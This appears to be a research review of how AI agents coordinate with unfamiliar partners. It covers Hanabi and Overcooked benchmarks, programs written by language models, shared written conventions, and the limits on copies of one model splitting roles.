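Testing agents with people is slow and hard to repeat, so researchers often use bots trained to imitate human players. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built such bots for the AH2AC2 benchmark. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from a Hanabi website. The players followed the H-Group conventions, a large collection of strategies that they learn, combine and adapt.

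The researchers first trained neural networks to predict a human player's next move. These networks played badly in unfamiliar situations, and the two-player versions scored zero in 11% and 18% of their self-play games. The researchers then improved them through reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from the human-like policy. The finished two-player bots almost never scored zero and averaged about 22.8 in self-play. In human games not used in training, their top-ranked move matched the player's actual move 63% of the time. They also gave hints about as often as people did.

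These checks suggest that the bots play much like members of this community, but Dizdarević and colleagues had not tested them in games with people. Players who have never learned the H-Group conventions might also play quite differently.

Chirra and colleagues tested several kinds of trained agents with these bots. They also used the Will-Hanabi bot, which members of the Hanabi community wrote, and set it to follow the beginners' level of the H-Group conventions. The table shows average scores in two-player games. R2D2 and PPO are the underlying learning algorithms.

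| Training method | Partners from other runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with low entropy | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| PPO with high entropy | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 (R2D2) | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 (PPO) | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

Higher entropy greatly improved scores with agents from other runs but not with the bots trained on human games. High-entropy agents averaged 11.64 with these bots, which was lower than the low-entropy average, though the difference may be due to chance. The low-entropy average has a standard error of 1.54 because some of those agents happened to suit the bots much better than others. The high-entropy agents all did about equally badly, with a standard error of only 0.09.

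Lucas and Allen's explanation for off-belief learning may also apply to high-entropy training. Under that explanation, separate runs converge on nearly the same policy, which other partners are unlikely to share. Copies and separately trained agents are almost interchangeable here, but only because the separate runs produce such similar agents.

The three methods with high scores between runs ranked in the opposite order when their partners were bots trained on human games. Level 4 off-belief agents scored lowest with one another and highest with these bots. Level 6 agents scored slightly higher with one another than level 4 agents did, but nearly five points lower with the bots. They also used a different learning algorithm, so the extra levels may not have caused the lower score.

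All four kinds of agent did badly with the Will-Hanabi bot, which scores 21.05 when it plays with itself. The bot follows written rules that the agents had not been given. Agents written by language models did much better with it when they had a description of its conventions. The bots trained on human games may be easier partners because they learned from players who mixed different strategies and because they take a partner's earlier moves into account.

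### What off-belief agents and people have in common

Fukushima and Puphal's measurements help explain why off-belief agents partly fit human play. The gap between expected and actual failures, which indicates how much players rely on conventions, was 26.2 percentage points for people and 21.7 for level 5 off-belief agents.

Fukushima and Puphal then made the comparison separately for 21 types of situation. The typical distance between agents and people fell from 15.9 points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2, so one step beyond literal interpretation captured much of what people do. Most of the remaining difference came from a few rare situations, especially those in which people used a hint about one card to tell a partner to play another. Agents at every level failed to learn this use of hints properly. When the hint named a colour, these plays exceeded the literal expectation by 61 points for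 people but by only 14 for level 5 agents.

People had this advantage because the agents lacked some of the conventions that this community had developed and taught. The people were not better players, since they averaged 18.52 points per game and the level 5 agents averaged 24.16.

### Overcooked with human partners

Hanabi partners have to interpret each other's hints, whereas players in the original Overcooked benchmark can both see the whole kitchen, so the difficulty lies in dividing the work and staying out of each other's way. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark, which is based on a popular video game. Two cooks put three onions into a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points, repeating this as often as they can before time runs out.

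Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens that require different kinds of coordination. In one, the cooks have to move around a ring without blocking each other. In another, neither cook can reach everything needed to make and serve a soup, so they must pass items across a counter.

An agent that expects its partner to play perfectly can make poor decisions. Suppose a soup is ready and another pot still needs an onion. Given where each is standing, the most efficient plan may be for the human to fetch the onion while the agent gets a dish and delivers the soup. If the human goes for a dish instead, an agent that expects the efficient plan will also go for a dish, and nobody will fetch the onion.

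Carroll and colleagues measured the problem by recording about 16 games between people in each kitchen and dividing them into two sets. They used one set to build a model that imitated human play, for an agent to train with, and the other to build a separate model as a test partner. Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the test partner, where they struggled to match even a simple imitation of a human player. Agents trained with the first human model did much better with the test partner.

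The test partner's mistakes explain only part of the drop, because an agent trained directly with that partner scored much higher with it than the self-play agents did. In tests with real people, training with a human model again helped in most kitchens, though the benefit was smaller.

### Training with many different partners

Collecting human games is expensive. Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a method called Fictitious Co-Play that uses a varied group of artificial partners instead. The researchers first train several self-play agents separately, so that they develop different conventions. They also save earlier versions of each agent, which play less skilfully. A new agent then trains with all of these partners and learns to do well with them on average. If *S* is the score that a policy π earns with a partner *q* drawn from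 the group *P*, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim P}\left[S(\pi,q)\right]$$

High-entropy training aims to remove differences between runs, whereas Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with partners from different runs so that it learns to adapt to them. For example, an agent that has trained with some partners that move clockwise and others that move anticlockwise has a reason to watch which way its partner is going. In Overcooked, Strouse and colleagues' Fictitious Co-Play agents scored significantly higher with people than agents trained by self-play or with a model of human play. People also strongly preferred them as partners.

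The method works only as well as its practice partners represent the people the agent will meet. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. Onion soup takes fewer moves there, so all the self-play partners learn to make it. A person who dislikes onions may want to make tomato soup. Because the agent has never practiced with a partner who does that, it spoils the person's soup. Training more partners the same way would not help, because they would also make onion soup.

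Fictitious Co-Play was also less successful in Hanabi. Dizdarević and colleagues trained an agent with 144 partners, four saved versions from each of 36 runs. It averaged 14.01 with the bots trained on human games, compared with 10.16 for a self-play agent and 21.04 for level 4 off-belief learning. They trained only one Fictitious Co-Play agent because of the computation required, so another run might have scored differently. Still, Hanabi allows a huge number of codes, and a group of self-play agents may include very few of the conventions that people use.

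### Training in many different environments

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) took nearly the opposite approach, training agents only by self-play but in a constantly changing environment. A habit such as "always use the left-hand pot" helps little when the pots keep moving, so agents may have to learn more general ways of working together.

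Jha and colleagues first tried varying the training environment in a role-splitting task, where two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points when they occupy different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents, so self-play produces an arbitrary rule about who goes where. The researchers randomised the starting positions and the green squares during training, but held out the fixed version for testing. Agents from separate runs scored 0.931 on the fixed version, where perfect coordination would score 0.955. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play did reasonably well on the fixed version, which they had trained on, but failed when the positions changed.

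The researchers then built a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different Overcooked kitchens. They trained every method for 3 billion steps and tested it with partners from separate runs. The agents trained in varied kitchens had never seen the five original layouts, but did better on them than agents trained specifically for those layouts. In 100 other new kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play scored zero, as did E3T, a self-play method that adds randomness to the partner's moves and trains the agent to predict them.

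Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people to play in two of the original kitchens. Agents trained in varied kitchens scored higher with these people than Fictitious Co-Play agents did, but lower than E3T agents, which had trained in the test kitchens. But people rated the agents from varied kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating than the E3T agents, and collided with them less often. Getting out of someone's way can take time, which may explain why the agents people rated best did not score highest.

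Varying the environment during training does not always prevent arbitrary conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested Jha and colleagues' method in a task where two agents must meet at the same one of two goals, whose positions varied during training. The agents coped well with new positions when they played with familiar partners, but their scores fell when the partners were new too. Even in Overcooked, agents trained in varied kitchens developed different habits. In the ring-shaped kitchen, for example, some preferred to move clockwise and others anticlockwise.

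Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained a group of agents in varied kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions of each, and then trained a new agent with this group, again in varied kitchens. The new agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which required it to anticipate its partner's moves. Removing this prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores. Jha and colleagues had earlier tried varying both partners and kitchens with standard models, without good results.

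In the matching task, with new partners and new goal positions, the combined method scored about twice as high as training in varied environments alone. It also scored highest in Overcooked with 73 people, who each played with six kinds of agent and rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating.

There is some evidence that these agents adjust to their partners. In one situation, an agent holding an onion tended to put it in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, because the partner would probably add another. With a less skilled partner, it more often chose a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would be made. Zhang and colleagues could also estimate a partner's level of training from the agent's internal state, and these estimates became more accurate as the game went on. The human study covered only two kitchens and did not include E3T, so it does not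 show whether the combined method would beat the agents that scored highest with people in Jha and colleagues' study.

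## Language models from different companies as partners

The trained agents described so far learned each game from scratch. Language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about lights, kitchens and card games, and the overlap between different companies' training text might help their models pick the same convention. Two studies from November 2026, both led by the same Oxford laboratory, give mixed evidence. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that leading models often failed to coordinate even in very small games. In the other study, Chirra and colleagues found that newer models could write programs that play well with unfamiliar partners in much harder games.

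### A light signal with two possible meanings

Hayler and colleagues focused on Cat and Dog, the game in which Alice can signal an animal to Bob with a free light, give up points to show it to him, or end the game for 1 point. In their version, she shows it by removing a wall, which uses up 5 points, and Bob gets half a point if he stops instead of guessing. A correct guess still earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, so removing the wall guarantees a net gain of 5.

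Suppose Bob guesses from the light, and let *q* be the probability that he reads it the way Alice intended. The signal then earns an average of

$$10q-10(1-q)=20q-10$$

This is more than 5 only if *q* is above ¾. Between strangers who are equally likely to use either code, *q* is ½ and signaling earns nothing on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

The researchers told each model that it would play with independently developed partners and should aim for a high score with them. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted in its reasoning that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and that removing the wall was safe. It then argued that a light that is on usually stands for the first option, the cat, and sent that signal. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that a light is an active warning, so "light on" meant dog. It called this "the natural convention"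 and did not consider stopping for half a point.

Gemini 3 Pro used the same code consistently, so it did well with another instance of itself. Other models had no usable code. When the researchers prompted each model 100 times in the same situation, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, and two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed it.

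More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 to 0.86 when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high, because it more often assumed a shared convention that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 improved, from never removing the wall at low effort to removing it 74% of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.2, removed the wall only 11% of the time even at high effort.

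Hayler and colleagues also changed the wording of the game without changing the payoffs, so a player reasoning from the payoffs would have made the same choice in every version. When a red and a blue light replaced "on" and "off", the GPT models removed the wall more often, but Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. The German version made Qwen3-14B even more likely to end the game for 1 point.

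### Programs that models wrote in one attempt

A language model can write a program to play the game instead of choosing each move itself. Hayler and colleagues had each of five models write six programs for Cat and Dog, in separate runs, and again told the models to suit unfamiliar partners. Each program can play both Alice and Bob, so its self-play score comes from pairing it with itself.

| Model that wrote the program | With its own partner | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
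|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Nearly all the programs used the light as a code. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each settled on the same code in separate runs, but their programs lost points on average when paired with those of other models. The other three models each produced different codes in different runs. Each model's score with its own programs comes from only three pairs, and a single pair accounts for the difference between Grok and DeepSeek, so the ranking of these models is unreliable. Still, the mismatched pairs show that copies of one model can write programs with opposite codes.

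Many programs relied on the order of the options. Some put cat before dog and on before off, so they used "on" for the cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they used "off" for the cat. Alphabetical order is also unreliable because it can change with the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

In a longer game, players can notice a mismatch and correct it, but many of these programs did not. Hayler and colleagues tested a ten-round version in which Alice uses a square or a circle to tell Bob whether the blue or the red lever is correct. Bob learns the right answer after each round. Alice can instead show him the correct lever, which guarantees 50 points if she does it every round. One program written by Grok followed the order in which the prompt listed the options, so a square meant blue. One written by Gemini used alphabetical order, so a circle meant blue.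 Neither program changed what its signals meant, so together they would misread every signal and lose 100 points. On average, programs scored 96 points with their own partner and 25 with programs written by other models.

The same problem arose in role-splitting tasks. In one game, two players start at opposite ends of a tunnel that is too narrow in the middle for both. GPT-5.2 wrote a program in which the player heading right goes first, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one in which that player waits. The researchers based this game on a video of two Waymo cars that kept trying to give way to each other.

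The names of the options sometimes helped programs coordinate. In one game, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and chooses A, B or C. Choosing B earns a safe 8 points, while using A and C as a code for the two cards can earn 10. Most programs used A for card 1 and C for card 2, and programs written by different models averaged 9.53 points when playing together. Methods that cannot use the names would earn only the safe 8. In a slightly different version, only the reverse code always earns 10. Some programs used it and others kept to alphabetical order, so the average between models was 6.48, less than choosing B would have earned.

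Models sometimes made better use of meaning when they chose moves directly than when they wrote programs to choose them. In a game where one player shows a card to help another pick the right one, models choosing directly gave the hints people tend to give and scored about as well as people. When the same kind of task required a program, they wrote programs that sorted the cards and matched them by position, and programs written separately misinterpreted each other's hints.

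### A shared written principle

Hayler and colleagues proposed that independent developers agree on a short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, to put in their agents' prompts. Their first version, which doesn't mention any particular game, tells an agent to avoid a signalling code if an equivalent one would work just as well, and avoid assigning roles that two symmetric players could swap. Other-play discourages the same kinds of choices.

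With this text, models choosing their own moves consistently removed the wall in Cat and Dog. In a test with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, all 16 combinations of Alice and Bob scored 5 in each of their five games. Examples of good coordination from three other games did not produce reliable results. The text also raised the average score when programs written by different models were paired, from −0.51 to 4.46, but the programs' average with their own partners fell from 9.75 to 5.50.

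The principle can make agents too cautious. In the ten-round game, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 83 when each played with another instance of itself and chose its own moves. With the text in their prompts, both scored 50, because they showed the lever every time instead of developing a code.

The text can also stop agents from taking different roles. In another game, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. Without the text, pairs of Grok agents failed in 14% of games, and their average score suggests that most of these failures were collapses. With it, they avoided collapses but failed in 30% of games, because each waited for the other to go first. Like other-play, the principle would not help drivers on the unmarked road.

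The researchers then searched automatically for a better text. One language model proposed changes, and the search kept those that improved scores between separately written programs in Cat and Dog and the bridge game. The resulting text was about a third as long. It advises agents to prefer actions that would still make sense under several plausible interpretations by a partner. It worked better than the handwritten version for Grok 4.1 Fast and brought modest gains between programs by different models. For models other than Grok, it did not improve scores between separate programs by the same model.

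### Programs that models test and revise

Chirra and colleagues gave newer models up to two hours to write a program, run it in self-play and revise it based on the results before the final test. They told each model to prepare for independently written partners and warned that the program with the highest self-play score might not be the best choice. The model could not test its program with those from other runs, read the game's source code or use the internet. The finished program then played without further help from the model. Each model did this in six fresh sessions, each with differently worded instructions.

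One of the games was Overcooked V2. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) had found that agents failed with unfamiliar partners in the original Overcooked largely because they reached situations they had not seen in training, which made the game a poor test of whether agents could agree on conventions. The new version gives the players different information and changes the recipe at random. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20.

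Three kinds of kitchen test different ways of sharing the recipe. In the button kitchens, players can give up 5 points to display it. In the demonstration kitchens, the player who knows the recipe can put the first ingredient in the pot to show the other what to cook. In the signalling kitchens, the players have to work out during the game what each other's signals mean. The table compares agents trained by ordinary self-play with programs written by Claude Fable 5.1.

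| Kitchen | Self-play training: own partner | Self-play training: other runs | Fable 5.1: own partner | Fable 5.1: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 172 | 36 | 200 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 195 | 40 | 212 | 203 |
| Button, simple | 154 | −55 | 134 | 134 |
| Button, ring | 164 | −12 | 158 | 130 |
| Signalling, simple | 145 | −81 | 174 | 172 |
| Signalling, wide | 194 | −30 | 231 | 218 |

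In the simple signalling kitchen, the trained agents scored 81 points lower on average with partners from other runs than with their own. Fable's programs did almost as well with partners from other runs. When paired with their own partners, the trained agents outscored Fable's programs in both button kitchens, perhaps because a private code meant they didn't have to press the button.

The best programs could adapt to a partner during play. In one program that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the simple signalling kitchen, the player who knows the recipe puts a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient the cook adds. This player reuses markers that produced the right response and tries others if the cook does nothing. If the marker changes after cooking has begun, the cook can treat the change as a correction, set the unwanted dish aside and update its interpretation of the marker.

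One of Fable's programs has three ways of asking for the same recipe. It switches to another, up to four times a game, if the pot stays empty for 20 steps or the cook starts adding the wrong ingredient. Fable had tested an earlier version with substitute partners it wrote itself and found that some could not read the program's signal. Fable then added a way to switch signals and checked that slow partners would not trigger it.

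Some programs did not adapt successfully. In the wide signalling kitchen, Claude Opus 5's programs averaged 209 with their own partners but 120 with partners from other runs. In the simple kitchen, programs from GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable model, averaged 54 with their own partners and 8 with partners from other runs.

Chirra and colleagues also tested Yokai. In the nine-card game with perfect memory, programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.3 with partners from other runs, and those by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.0, compared with 4.8 for the best method that Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested. When players had to remember the cards themselves, Fable's programs scored 6.9 and Astra's 6.5, while a small group of people had averaged 5.7. In the full 16-card game, both models' programs averaged 8.0 with partners from other runs, while agents trained by ordinary self-play had scored zero even with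 the partners they trained with.

Programs written by different models could also work together. In the Overcooked V2 and Yokai settings tested, they scored higher than the best earlier results between separate runs of a single training method. Among pairs of different models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest. Some combinations still did worse than programs with their own partners, but two capable models from different companies could be better partners than a capable and a weak model from the same company.

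### Written rules and human conventions

The programs were weaker at Hanabi. Those written by the four leading models averaged between 19.7 and 21.9 points in self-play, compared with more than 24 for the best trained networks. Chirra and colleagues suggest that it is difficult to write explicit rules for tracking a long history of hints.

However, a program can follow conventions that its author has read. The researchers gave the models a description of the beginners' level of the H-Group conventions, with worked examples, and told them that their partners would have the same description. The table shows the effect on two-player scores with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows these conventions, and with the bots trained on human games.

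| Model that wrote the program | Will-Hanabi bot, no description | Will-Hanabi bot, with description | Human-trained bots, no description | Human-trained bots, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 | 15.53 | 16.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 | 18.60 | 17.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 | 17.02 | 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 | 19.34 | 18.17 |

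The description raised Fable's score with the Will-Hanabi bot from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself. A written agreement produced much of the coordination that agents usually need joint training to achieve. The description helped much less with the bots trained on human games, and two models scored lower with them. These bots imitate people who combine the beginners' rules with more advanced ones, so a partner that follows the beginners' rules closely may not suit them as well.

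A model must also be able to turn the rules into a working program. With the description, the self-play score of GPT-5.6 Luna's programs fell from 13.82 to 1.54, and the scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell by more than five points.

The rules let stronger models use moves that are hard to discover through self-play. One is the finesse, in which a player hints at a card that cannot be played yet. The next player infers that they hold the missing card and plays it, which makes the hinted card playable. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs attempted the finesse in 0.35% of suitable situations without the description and 43% with it. Agents trained by self-play with high entropy never attempted it.

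Chirra and colleagues then combined written programs with trained networks. A network learns through high-entropy self-play, but also incurs a penalty when it gives a low probability to the program's move. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}$$

The first term falls as the network's self-play score rises. The second is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(a_{\text{program}}\mid\tau)\right]$$

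Here τ is everything the player has seen and done so far, *a*<sub>program</sub> is the move the program would make, and π is the probability the network gives that move. The imitation penalty is about 0.7 when this probability is 0.5 and about 3 when it is 0.05. The researchers set λ, the weight on the penalty, to 0.2, so the network can depart from the program when doing so improves its play enough.

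In two-player Hanabi, networks guided by Astra's programs scored 24.28 in self-play and 24.14 when paired with networks from other runs. They averaged 21.75 with the bots trained on human games and 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot, slightly more than that bot scores with itself. Networks guided by Fable's programs did almost as well. The program acts like the small initial preference in the driving game, but it steers every run towards a convention that people already use.

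The networks' advantage over written programs depended on the number of players. With five players, Astra's programs averaged 20.91 with the Will-Hanabi bot, higher than the 20.03 averaged by the networks they guided.

### Why the two studies differ

Stronger models account for part of the difference. When Chirra and colleagues allowed only one attempt, as Hayler and colleagues had, GPT-6 Astra's programs still worked better with partners from other runs than the strongest older training method did in nine of ten settings. But a model that does well in one kind of task may not do well in another. GPT-5.6 Sol usually sent an ambiguous signal in Cat and Dog, yet its programs for Overcooked V2 worked well with partners from other runs. Chirra and colleagues did not test their programs in Cat and Dog, so it is unknown whether Sol's programs would have removed the wall after the same revision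 process.

Revision also raised scores between runs. Across three models in ten settings, revised programs scored higher than the first versions the models submitted for testing in all 30 comparisons, and higher than programs written in a single attempt in 25. In the simple demonstration kitchen, GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from 88 with a single attempt to 174 after revision. Astra gained less. Its average in Hanabi rose only from 18.9 to 19.4, and in the wide signalling kitchen its single-attempt programs did slightly better than its revised ones.

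In both studies, the models were told to prepare for unfamiliar partners, so the objective cannot explain why the results differed. Within the second study, however, changing the objective made a large difference. Chirra and colleagues repeated the Overcooked V2 experiment with the same models, tools and time limit, but told the models to maximise only self-play and selected the program with the highest self-play score. More capable models then scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. They were better at finding private conventions that worked only with their own partner. When the objective was to prepare for unfamiliar partners, more capable models scored higher in play between runs.

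In these comparisons, the same model wrote both programs in a pair, in separate runs. These runs used the same weights, whereas separate training runs produce agents with different weights. The two programs could still be incompatible, so the instruction to prepare for unfamiliar partners mattered too.

The games also differed in whether players could recover from a mistake. A misunderstanding ends Cat and Dog, while a cook in Overcooked V2 can serve one wrong dish and do better next time. This gives adaptive programs an advantage, but only if they use the opportunity. Hayler and colleagues' ten-round game also let players correct mistakes, but many programs kept their original code.

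Shared training text is the hardest explanation to test. Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models remembered the kitchens or known strategies for them. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens or describe the coordination problems they posed, but its programs did better when paired across runs than every older method the researchers compared. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six, though neither could reproduce a layout exactly.

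The researchers also designed two new kitchens. In the first, Fable's programs averaged 76 with their own partners and 64 with partners from other runs, while agents trained by self-play averaged 90 and 31. In the second, Fable's programs averaged 80 and 75, and the self-play agents averaged 80 and 36. Programs by different models also worked together in these kitchens. Remembered solutions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the results in Overcooked V2.

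Prior knowledge probably played a larger part in Hanabi. The four models tested scored 83% to 89% on questions about the H-Group conventions, but only 42% to 75% on worked examples. This knowledge may help explain why Fable's programs scored 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot even without a description of its rules, while an agent trained by off-belief learning scored 5.19.

The checks cannot rule out more general effects of shared training text. A model may use knowledge that it does not state when asked directly. Models may also have learned similar ideas about what an action communicates, such as holding up an ingredient to request it, or similar ways of programming a cooperative player. Both would carry over to a new kitchen. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of such knowledge, and note that people also rely on a shared understanding of actions when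 they work with strangers.

Hayler and colleagues' results suggest that this background helps when the models' shared associations favour one answer. Models agreed easily in such cases, as with A for card 1, but failed to agree when the same background offered plausible reasons for opposite answers, as with the light.

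## Copies of one model that know they are copies

An agent that knows its partner is a copy of itself can predict the partner's choice by working out what it would do in the partner's place. Suppose two copies of a language model have to name the same meeting place in a city without communicating. If one copy decides on the main railway station, it can expect the other to do the same. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

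A copy can predict what another copy will do only to the extent that the model is consistent. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. Copies in different roles answer different questions, because one has to send a signal and the other has to read it.

The reasoning also fails when the copies have to choose differently. Suppose two copies meet in a corridor too narrow for both. If one concludes that it would go first, it should expect the other to go first too, so it should wait. But the other copy can reason the same way, and then both wait.

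### The limit on splitting roles

As the first section noted, two copies that have the same information and each independently pick the first role with probability *p* cannot split the roles reliably. Adding up the two ways of splitting gives

$$P(\text{split})=2p(1-p)=\tfrac12-2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

The squared term is never negative, so the probability that the copies split is at most ½. It reaches ½ only when each copy in effect tosses a fair coin, and it is 0 when the copies always make the same choice.

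The limit is much lower for larger teams. If four copies have to fill four roles and pick them with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₄, there are 4! = 24 ways to assign the roles, and each has probability *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄. The product is largest when all four probabilities are ¼, so

$$P(\text{all four roles filled})\le\frac{4!}{4^4}=\frac{24}{256}\approx 9\%$$

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove the general version for any number of agents choosing among any number of targets. The limit depends only on those two numbers, so a better model, a cleverer shared prompt or a different amount of randomness cannot raise it.

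Anything that distinguishes the copies can remove the limit. If copy A picks the first role with probability *p* and copy B picks it with a different probability *r*, they take different roles with probability *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*, which is 1 when *p* is 1 and *r* is 0. Two policies that trained together can achieve this because each can learn its own role. Copies can achieve it if their prompts number them and both follow the rule "player 1 takes the first role". They still need a convention, since "player 2 takes the first role" would work just as well, but they only have to pick the same rule, which is a matching task.

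Copies that act partly at random can also end up making different choices by trying again. If they have an even chance of doing so in each round, the chance that they are still making the same choice after five rounds is 1 in 32. Once their choices differ, each copy can remember its own and they can use that difference from then on. Yuan and colleagues mention a reinforcement-learning method by Patil and colleagues (2026) that uses chance more deliberately, by sampling a rank ordering while the agents act.

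Two games in Hayler and colleagues' experiments show how differences and repetition help copies coordinate. In the narrow tunnel, where players coming from opposite ends can retry when they block each other, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents got through in all 50 games, and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents failed in 2%. In a matching game, two players chose among five identical levers for ten rounds, with the levers numbered differently for each player. Random choices would match in about two of the ten rounds. Pairs of Grok agents averaged 6.1 matches, and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents averaged 7.2.

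### One-shot games between declared copies

Without repetition or messages, copies have to rely on reasoning alone. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested this with 13 models in about 53,000 single-round games. They told each model that its counterparts were running the same model. Two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, run on their companies' servers, and the other 11 are open-weight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

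In the two-player games, each model saw a payoff table with two to ten options, was asked to maximise its own reward, and gave a probability for each option. The researchers rotated the option labels between trials so that a model that habitually picked the first one listed would not appear to be coordinating.

They compared each pair's combined payoff with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. The score is

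$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a-N}{O-N} & \text{if } a\ge N\\[2ex]\dfrac{a-N}{N-W} & \text{if } a<N\end{cases}$$

Here *a* is the pair's combined payoff, *O* is the best possible combined payoff, and *W* is the worst. *N* is the combined payoff in the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. A score of 1 is the best possible result, 0 matches that equilibrium's payoff, and −1 is the worst.

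In the dancing game from the first section, the partners earn 2 in total if they step in different directions and 0 if they don't. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each tosses a coin, and together they earn 1 on average. Copies that always make the same choice score −1. A score of −0.5 would mean that they step in different directions only a quarter of the time, half as often as with coin tosses.

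Most models did reasonably well when both players had to make the same choice to get the best result. In the stag hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in this game and in another where players contribute to a shared benefit.

Those strengths did not carry over to games that reward different choices. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5, much worse than choosing at random. Some open models, such as Gemma 4 E4B (−0.88), also did very badly in the battle of the sexes, where both players want to match but each prefers a different option, so one has to give way. Larger open models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

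The two hosted models were exceptions. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that reward different choices, and Gemini 3.5 Flash got the best possible result in five of the seven types of game. Two copies with identical information could not have come close to these scores in games that reward different choices, so something must have distinguished them. Sinishaw and colleagues write in their discussion that the players had no number to break the tie, but in describing their method they say they queried the two instances as Players 1 and 2. The hosted models may have used those labels, or their position in the payoff table, while several open models did not.

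Larger teams did worse. The researchers tested games between two teams of two or three agents, using only the open models because of the cost. With two options, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 E4B each scored 0.13 in the game where both teams benefit from choosing in similar proportions, and most other models scored below zero. With three options, scores fell below zero in nearly every type of game, and Gemma 4 E4B's score dropped from 0.13 to −0.12. Adding options made little difference in two-player games. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that an agent on a team has to consider many possible combinations of choices instead of anticipating a single partner's choice. Three agents with three options can divide in ten ways.

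All 13 models knew that they were playing with copies, so the experiment does not measure how much that knowledge helped.

### False confidence in a shared convention

Hayler and colleagues measured the effect of this knowledge in Cat and Dog, the game in which Alice can send Bob a free but ambiguous light signal or give up points to show him the animal. They told the model in its prompt that the other player was an identical instance of the same model in a different role. With this information, a model that interpreted the light consistently could use it safely and earn the full 10 points instead of the guaranteed 5.

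Telling models that they faced a copy made coordination worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall, the safe option, about 75% of the time to only about 5%. Otherwise it turned the light on whichever animal it saw, so the light didn't show which animal was there, and guessing from it earns nothing on average. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think had removed the wall in over 95% of cases, but after being told, they did so only about half the time when they saw a dog. In Bob's role, models also became more likely to guess instead of stopping for half a point.

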